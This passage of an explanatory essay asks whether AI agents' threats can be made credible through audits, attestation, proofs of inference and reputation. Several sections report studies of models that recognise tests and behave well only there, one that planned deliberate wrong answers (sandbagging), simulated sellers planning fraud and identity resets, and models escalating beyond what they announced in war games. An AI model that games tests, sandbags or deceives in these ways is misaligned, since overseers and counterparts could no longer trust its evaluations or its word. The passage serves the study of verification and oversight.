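Passing this test didn't guarantee the same behaviour either. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, yet scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions where the official version scored 84%. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

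A provider is harder to catch if it substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents an audit for this case, which requires the weights of the advertised model. The auditor calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it, adjusts for settings that honest providers vary, and counts the replies that are still too surprising. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. When a provider replaced 10% of replies, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged no honest provider more than 7% of the time. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected a 10% substitution.

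Small changes to a model can be harder still to detect from text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of four models from that of their quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save money. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues also point out that a provider could learn to spot well-known audit questions and send only those to the genuine model.

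These audits accumulate evidence over many replies, so they are best at catching a provider that cheats steadily. An incumbent that wants to appear committed to fighting needs to cheat only once, when a real entrant arrives. Until then it can answer every query with the fighting agent, so even a perfect audit would find nothing wrong.

### Hashes and secure hardware

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the incumbent publishes its agent's hash before anyone inspects the agent, entrants can confirm that they all received the same file, and the incumbent can't later pass off another file as the original. But the hash doesn't show which file the incumbent's computers are running.

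Attestation by secure hardware lets an entrant check whether the agent it inspected is the one running. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The entrant can check the signature and compare the hash with the inspected agent's. If the hashes match and the chip is sound, the inspected agent is the one now running.

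This protection slows the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection cut total output per second by about 3% and lengthened the wait for the first word by 16%. With one request at a time, it cut output per second by 15%.

As Cai and colleagues note, users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 protection covers. This exclusion matters for deterrence because an incumbent that runs its own agent has the chip in its own building and a reason to tamper with it. Entrants would have more reason to believe an attestation from a cloud company with no stake in the market.

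### Proving where a reply came from

A proof of inference doesn't require trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works much like a hash. It then runs the model on a prompt and computes a mathematical proof that those weights produce the reply it gives. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the whole computation. In some systems, the checker learns nothing about the weights, so an incumbent could prove without handing over the model that its agent is the one entrants had queried.

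Such proofs have become much faster to produce, though they still take far longer than running the model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of about 6 cents. Per parameter and token, this was 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, a system from 2024. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced another system, FlashProve, which works with a much larger model. In the table, FlashProve's overhead comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the other figures come from Solberg.

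| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| What a proof checks | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | By default, one token |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |
| How often the proved model's top choice of token differs from the original's | 14% | 7% or 9%, depending on the text |

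The last row is there because both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, which changes the model slightly. An entrant should therefore inspect the whole-number version, which is the one the proof covers. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and its proof still passes if a provider cuts a reply short. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial APIs, handles random choices.

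Proofs of inference have a more basic limitation for deterrence. A proof can't exist until the agent has replied, but the entrant has to decide whether to enter before the incumbent responds. Proof that the fighting agent answered an earlier query doesn't show that it will be the one to respond to entry. Proofs could support a threat if the incumbent's actions had no effect without them. For example, an online marketplace could accept the incumbent's prices only with a proof that the committed agent had set them.

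### How closely does a copy match?

An entrant that has the weights could also run its own copy of the agent and compare the results. But the same model given the same prompt doesn't always produce the same reply, even when it always outputs the most likely token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on one prompt gave 80 different replies. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny but occasionally change a token. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which two runs match until one token differs and then diverge.

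Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the provider's text instead of regenerating it. The verifier goes through the text one token at a time and checks whether it would have chosen the same next token, using the same random seed as the provider (the number from which a computer generates its random draws). More than 98% of tokens then match. If the provider has secretly compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, the check detects this almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The method requires no extra work from the provider.

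Exact repetition is also possible. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary software repeats its results to the last bit if the hardware, software versions and number of simultaneous requests are the same. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also reproduced the exact results of several Nvidia chips with a program running on an ordinary processor. To let others check its work, a provider mainly has to record how many requests it was handling at each step.

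Alternatively, the provider can make its results independent of the other requests. The overhead of doing this has fallen quickly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first widely discussed version, in September 2025, lowered output per second by about 61.5%, and that another team soon reduced the loss to 34%. Cankaya puts the first version's loss at only about 20%. The report on the Chinese model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its own method's overhead as negligible when generating text, and the method in *Detent* (2026) increased typical response time by 3.5% to 5.1%.

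Methods that need little extra computation are not always reliable, however. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the reproducible modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. Three of the four had no mismatches with a Llama model, but all four had some with a Gemma model. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than either program running in normal mode.

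Rounding errors are another source of randomness, so an entrant's copy of the incumbent's agent may not act as the agent itself does. This probably matters little if the agent has a plain instruction to fight, and more if it is nearly indifferent between fighting and not fighting.

Differences in how providers set up a model can matter much more than rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies serving Kimi K2, in which some versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used outside tools. They also mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens. A copy running on the entrant's own computer would have predicted such a model poorly, although nobody was cheating.

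None of these studies tests whether a copy makes the same strategic choice as the deployed agent. Matching tokens are only a rough guide, because two replies can express the same decision in mostly different words, and changing a single word can reverse the decision.

### Instructions, memory and tools

An entrant may have the right weights and still not know how the agent will behave. A language model's behavior also depends on its system prompt (standing instructions that the owner puts before each conversation), notes from earlier sessions, and information from tools such as databases. The incumbent could give entrants its real model with an instruction to fight any entry, while deploying the same model with an extra line that tells it to yield once the entrant is in.

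Honest providers often add default system prompts without documenting them, so a hidden prompt alone isn't evidence of bad faith. *API-TAIL* has to allow for such prompts to avoid flagging honest providers. An incumbent that wants entrants to believe its threat therefore has to disclose its instructions in a form they can check.

A hash of the weights doesn't cover the prompt, but the owner can publish a hash of the whole package, including the prompt, stored memory and list of tools. Attestation can then show that the hardware loaded this package. It doesn't cover text that arrives afterwards, unless the attested program rejects or records any new instructions.

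As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, a proof of inference certifies the requested result only if it ties together the model, the input and the computation. If the provider adds a hidden line, the reply no longer comes from running the model on the disclosed prompt, so the provider cannot produce an honest proof for that prompt. The verifier must know the full prompt, or at least have a commitment to it. Rerunning the agent can also reveal a hidden line through a mismatch between the two replies, but only after the agent has acted and only if the line affected the reply.

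Tools are harder to secure. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proof systems cover only the language model's own computation, so a provider could invent tool results to steer an agent. In the chain-store game, an agent bound to fight any entry won't fight if its sales data never show that anyone has entered, even if its weights, instructions and proofs are all genuine. The owner could also disconnect the tool that changes prices. To bind the agent's behaviour, the incumbent would have to secure these connections too, for instance by having the marketplace sign the sales data and carry out the agent's price changes directly.

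### Updates and overrides

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update. The update delayed the change by several months to make detection less likely, so a customer who tested a printer just after the update would have found nothing wrong.

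A new hash would have shown that the software had changed, but not what the change would do. After the update was installed, the behaviour changed while the hash stayed the same, because the delayed instruction was already in the file. An inspector can find such an instruction only by reading the code or by testing it with the clock set to a later date. For a large neural network, testing may be the only option.

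Attestation has a similar weakness, since it only covers what is running at one moment. An entrant can request a new attestation just before it enters, but the owner can replace the agent a minute later. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about resellers, where a passed check provides no evidence about later requests.

The owner can close this gap by delaying updates, without giving them up forever. If the attested program accepts a change only after a month's public notice, it is effectively fixed for any entrant that can come in and see the incumbent's response within that month. The owner could still switch the machine off, and the outcome would then depend on what happens without the agent. Switching it off amounts to yielding if the agent has to cut prices to start a fight, but it starts the fight if a price cut will go ahead unless the agent cancels it.

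The incumbent could also leave a deposit with a third party, which it loses if it doesn't fight an entrant. Fighting costs the incumbent 1, so any deposit above 1 removes the incentive to overrule the agent. A price war is public, so the third party can tell whether one happened without inspecting any software. The deposit alone makes the threat credible, so the AI agent adds nothing. As with contracts for human agents, the threat fails if the incumbent, the entrant and the third party can all agree to cancel the deposit after entry.

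### An agent that recognises the test

So far, the owner has created the difference between the agent inspected and the agent that acts. But an agent can also behave differently in a test, and it doesn't need to be intelligent to do so. Kovařík and colleagues note that some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode while it lasted.

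Language models sometimes recognise tests without being programmed to. In an example from the same paper, the documentation given to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 stated that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. The model first planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that it was probably being tested for this behaviour, and answered correctly. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues described models' scores on benchmarks of this kind of awareness as non-trivial but not particularly impressive, and expected the scores to rise. Models have become far more capable since then, so they probably recognise tests more often now.

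To see how much recognition matters, Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that has built a coding assistant. Before testing it, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it wants to write insecure code once deployed. The company then runs 1,000 tests and, if the assistant never writes insecure code in them, uses it 10,000 times.

| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance of passing every test | Insecure programs after passing |
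|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever happens | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test and behaves well in it | 100% | 10,000 |
| Can't distinguish tests from real use and plans accordingly | 37% | 10 |

In the first row, passing is nearly conclusive evidence that the assistant is aligned, but in the second it is no evidence. The assistant in the third row tries to misbehave as often as it can without being caught, and its best plan is to write insecure code about one time in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, a pass then lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%.

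Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call the two benefits of such testing "screening" and "disciplining". Tests screen agents by exposing some of the misaligned ones, here 63% of them. They discipline agents because an agent that can't rule out being in a test behaves better in real use, here by writing 10 insecure programs instead of 10,000. Chen and colleagues show that with enough tests, a tester can make either effect as strong as it likes if it commits in advance to how it will test and respond. A tester that can't commit gains from testing only if the agent can't remember whether it has already been tested.

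These results assume that the agent finds its best plan, which may be difficult. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that finding the best plan for an agent with this kind of forgetfulness is computationally hard in general. In their experiments, a leading commercial solver solved only tiny problems. Chen and colleagues also take the mix of aligned and misaligned agents as given, as Kovařík and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 paper on unpredictable randomness. But an incumbent can choose an agent that it expects to pass.

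In practice, an agent will often have clues about whether it is in a test or in real use. Chen and colleagues find that screening can still work, depending on the clues. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent whose clues are occasional but conclusive. If real use often contains such a clue, a misaligned agent can behave well until it sees one, so it passes every test, and adding more tests doesn't help. If the clues appear mainly in tests, their absence suggests real use, so the agent misbehaves when it sees none, and tests that happen to lack a clue can catch it.

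### How recognition brings bluffing back

In the earlier example, an entrant with a copy of a normal incumbent could expose the incumbent by asking the copy what it would do in the 20th town. This fails if the copy recognises the question as a test and answers as a tough incumbent would. The following calculation, which is not a published result, shows how reliably the copy must recognise tests to avoid exposing the incumbent.

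Suppose the entrant in the one-town game first runs one simulated entry. A truly bound agent always fights. A bluffer recognises the test with probability r and fights, and otherwise takes it for a real entry and yields. When a real entrant arrives, the bluffer yields. Let b be the prior probability that the agent is bound. It passes the test with probability b + (1 − b)r, and after a pass, the entrant stays out if at least half of this total comes from bound agents. That requires b ≥ (1 − b)r, or

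b ≥ r/(1 + r).

If bluffers never recognise the test, a pass proves that the agent is bound. If they always recognise it, the entrant needs a prior of 50%, the same as with no test.

The same test also affects bluffing in the 20-town game. Suppose that before the first town, everyone sees one test in which a copy of the incumbent faces the 20th entrant. The incumbent starts with a reputation of 1%, and a normal incumbent that fails the test earns nothing.

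| Chance that a bluffer recognises the test | Prior needed for a pass to deter in one town | Reputation after a pass, starting from 1% | Normal incumbent's average payoff over 20 towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.2% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 33% | 2.0% | 15 |
| 90% | 47% | 1.1% | 25.2 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.0% | 28 |

If the normal incumbent recognises the test 90% of the time, it keeps nine tenths of what it would earn by bluffing without a test. If it recognises the test only 10% of the time, it usually fails, but a pass raises its reputation enough to deter the first 17 entrants instead of the first 14. In the one-town game with a prior of only 1%, a single pass deters an entrant only if bluffers recognise the test about 1% of the time or less.

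Repeating the test helps only if a bluffer might recognise one test and miss the next. If a bluffer recognises each of ten independent tests with 90% probability, it passes all of them 35% of the time, and the prior needed in one town falls from 47% to 26%.

The bluffer in this calculation assumes that any entry it doesn't recognise as a test is real. A more careful one would realise that a real entrant comes in only after seeing a copy yield. If its copies always fight, any entry it faces is almost certainly a test, so it should fight, like the incumbent that might be inside a joint simulation. This is disciplining again, but here it helps the incumbent by making its threat genuine.

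If real entries sometimes contain a sure sign that they are real, the careful agent yields when it sees the sign and fights otherwise, so it passes every test. With a 1% prior that the agent is bound, entrants still stay out if the sign appears in no more than about half of real entries, because they then face at least an even chance of a fight. An entrant that makes its tests more realistic can therefore end up worse off. It would have entered and earned 1 against a normal incumbent that it could not test at all.

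## What reputation still does when agents are transparent

An entrant that has read the incumbent's program and seen that it fights entry still has to trust the owner to run that program and not change it. Attestation reduces the trust needed but doesn't rule out a later change. The owner can earn the remaining trust with a record of deploying the agents it showed to entrants and leaving them unchanged when somebody entered. The reputation then belongs to the owner, or to the developer that controls the agent's updates.

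### When honouring the design pays

Suppose an owner has published a fighting agent and an entrant comes in anyway, perhaps by mistake. The owner can secretly replace the agent with one that yields, which saves the 1 that a fight would cost. But if others discover the replacement, nobody believes the owner's designs again and it loses 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth

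0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + ... = 18.

Honouring the design is therefore worthwhile if the probability of discovery is at least 1/18, or about 6%. This threshold is calculated from the payoffs in the running example, not taken from a published result, and it changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Situation | Replacement saves | Discovery costs | Probability of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
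| As above | 1 | 18 | 6% |
| Discovery comes ten periods later | 1 | 6.3 | 16% |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| A fight costs 10 | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| A developer answers for ten incumbents' agents | 1 | 180 | 0.6% |

In the chain-store game, later entrants see how the incumbent responded, so discovery is certain. The threshold matters when the response is private, for instance if the two firms quietly agree to share the market. If a fight costs more than 18, the owner gains by replacing the agent even when discovery is certain, so the owner's reputation can't support the threat. The owner would have to be unable to change the agent.

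False accusations also raise the chance of discovery needed for deterrence. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) considers marketplaces where the platform sees only noisy, biased complaints about language-model sellers. If false reports ruined an honest owner's name in 5% of periods, the name's future would be worth only 12.4, and deterring a real replacement would require a 13% chance of discovery.

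### The last town again

If everyone knows that there are only 20 towns, the owner loses nothing if caught replacing the agent in the 20th, and so would replace it there. The 20th entrant expects this and enters regardless of what the published program contains. By Selten's argument, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a game in which strangers take turns deciding whether to help each other. Self-interested players never help if they know which round is the last, even if everyone can see the full record. If there is no known last round, they can sustain helping when their discount factor is at least the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

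Hidden types still solve the problem, but they are now types of owner. Suppose entrants believe there is a 1% chance that the owner never departs from a published design. If they can see every response, this is the original game with an honest owner in place of the tough incumbent, so an owner with normal goals can bluff the first 14 entrants as before. Entrants can query a copy of the agent as often as they like without exposing the bluff, because the agent really is built to fight and they have no copy of the owner. News about the owner, such as an account from a former employee, could still weaken the owner's reputation.

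### A reputation for honesty

Even if there is no last town, entrants might never believe published designs. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies when a patient player can be sure that this won't happen.

In each period of their model, a long-lived player privately learns its current costs and which actions it can take. It announces what it will do, then acts at the same time as a new opponent. Later opponents see whether it kept its word. The player may be honest or opportunistic. Both types have the same payoffs and choose their announcements strategically, but the honest type announces only what it can do, and then does it. An honest player can announce something different each period, unlike the tough type in the earlier models, which always fights.

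That flexibility is valuable. In a version of their example, a firm can supply high quality cheaply in 80% of periods, but doing so is expensive in the rest. If customers trust the firm, supplying high quality earns it 1 in a cheap period and −1 in an expensive one. A firm that relies on a reputation for always supplying high quality may earn only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per period on average. A firm whose promises customers believe can promise high quality only when it is cheap, and earn 0.8.

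The theorem is that a patient player of either type earns at least nearly this higher payoff in every Nash equilibrium if opponents are slightly unsure what the player is able to do. This requires that each action is occasionally the only one available. If the firm can supply only high quality in 1% of periods and only low quality in another 1%, its guaranteed payoff is about 0.78.

Without that doubt, the firm may earn nothing. Customers might take any promise of high quality as a sign that the firm is lying. Honest firms would then avoid making the promise, and nothing would correct the customers' belief. If an honest firm sometimes has no choice but to supply high quality, it has to announce this, so the promise no longer proves dishonesty. Each time customers disbelieve the promise and the firm keeps it, the firm's reputation rises, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

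A published design is an announcement of this kind. Entrants might similarly assume that every published threat is a bluff, and Fudenberg and colleagues list entry deterrence among the games where the bad equilibrium can occur. It would help if a few honest owners could get only fighting agents, perhaps because their supplier sells no other kind. The model also requires later opponents to learn, for every period, whether the player kept its word. An audit of the deployed agent could show this even in towns where the entrant stayed out.

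Honesty has less of an advantage over toughness when the announcement is a threat. The firm has to deliver high quality every time it promises it, but an owner whose threat works doesn't have to carry it out. Honesty's advantage appears when some entrants come in by mistake. If 5% do and a fight costs x, a believed threat is worth 1.9 − 0.05x, so the owner is better off without it in any town where x exceeds 38. An owner known for honesty can publish a yielding agent in those towns and keep its reputation, while one known for toughness would have to fight there or lose its reputation everywhere.

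### What the code leaves out

A program may contain an instruction to sell below cost for a year without showing whether its owner has the money to do it. Past price wars are weak evidence that the owner does, because they show only what it could afford at the time and used up some of its money. An entrant would learn more from audited accounts or a deposit.

Code also doesn't reveal how much the owner would lose by keeping its word. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) models a seller that always gains by cheating a customer who trusts it. Cheating earns the seller 1, and behaving well earns it 1 minus a cost that only the seller knows. Suppose customers trust the seller if they think it is at least 50% likely to behave well. If they knew that its cost was 0.6, a patient seller could earn at most 0.4 per period. If they think the cost might be as low as 0.2, the same seller can earn up to 0.62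 by cheating some of the time and then rebuilding its reputation.

Pei's results, which extend to entry deterrence, also show a limit to what customers can learn from a seller's record. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, all sellers except those with the highest and lowest possible costs behave well equally often in the long run, here half the time, so their average conduct doesn't reveal which of them has the higher cost.

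An owner's record of leaving its agents unchanged is the most direct evidence about whether it will revise them in future, but it may not predict what the owner will do when the stakes are higher. If a replacement has a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss from making one is 1.8. The owner would then leave every agent unchanged while it loses 1 from a fight, but replace the agent the first time it would lose 2.

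### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries that record agents' reputations, launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and is already in wide use. One registry gives each agent an identity, another collects feedback from its clients, and a third is meant for independent checks such as attestations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the system on three blockchains up to mid-May. It found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records, but the third registry was not yet running.

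| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback without evidence of any interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of submitting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

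Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. This doesn't prove collusion, since a legitimate service might fund its users' accounts. But even if none of the flagged reviewers colluded, the reviews lack supporting evidence and the scores are easy to manipulate. On each blockchain, a single top rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100.

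The feedback mostly concerns whether an agent is reliable, reachable or good at its job, so it helps others decide whether to trust the agent, not whether to believe its threats. An incumbent could try to record its fights in such a registry, but it could also pay less than a cent for a report of a fight that never happened. Normal incumbents would buy these reports as readily as tough incumbents would, so entrants would learn nothing from the reports.

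The identities are also poorly suited to tracking an owner's reputation. Each one is a token that its holder can sell, and the holder can change the file describing the agent. A record of honest deployments could therefore end up attached to a different agent with a different owner. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment system in which a group can't increase the total credit it receives from honest agents by creating extra identities. This would limit the gains from fake identities but wouldn't show whether an owner keeps its word.

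### How language models respond to a reputation

Most of the experiments also concern trust. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. Scores ran from 0% if everyone defected to 100% if everyone cooperated. The models scored 7% without any help, 32% when they saw their partners' past behaviour, and only 23% when they also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. They scored 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner, 70% when they could hand the decision to a mediator with a published plan, and 80% when they could sign contracts with payments. Binding arrangements worked much better than records, although theory allows full cooperation with either. The models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

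In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) told models that their partner in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma had a cooperative or a competitive reputation. Reasoning models cooperated in 62% of rounds when the partner's reputation was cooperative and 42% when it was competitive. The partner's behavior mattered much more than its reputation. Reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. In the last round against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Neither model followed backward induction, which calls for defecting from the first round.

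A simulated marketplace shows the same weakness at the end of the game. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an older model, to play sellers that could pass off poor goods as good ones. When only ratings held the sellers back, their answers to the researchers' questions showed that all of them planned to exploit the final period, and 63% planned to escape a bad record by starting again under a new identity. Fraudulent sales averaged about 46 per run with ratings alone and 14 when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false.

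New identities would also weaken an owner's reputation for honouring its designs. If the owner could take a new name and deter entrants again after three periods, it would lose 4.9 instead of 18 when caught failing to honour a design. Discovery would then have to be just over 20% likely to deter it from doing so.

The main evidence on threats is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle levels of escalation, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents failed to adjust, wrongly treating its honesty at low stakes as evidence that it would be honest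 when much more was at stake.

GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, which invited attack. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. With a deadline, it won six of eight, in some cases by suddenly escalating against opponents that expected it to hold back. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent cited its habit of doing less than it announced. Shortly afterward, on the last turn, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war.

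Payne reports that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. This figure barely measures deterrence in the chain-store sense, because it counts responses in crises already under way, and a threat that keeps an entrant out leaves no action to count. It does suggest that models often respond to threats by escalating, which an owner should consider before relying on a published threat. The few threats that worked came from players that had already carried one out, so a record of action still mattered among players that couldn't read each other's code.
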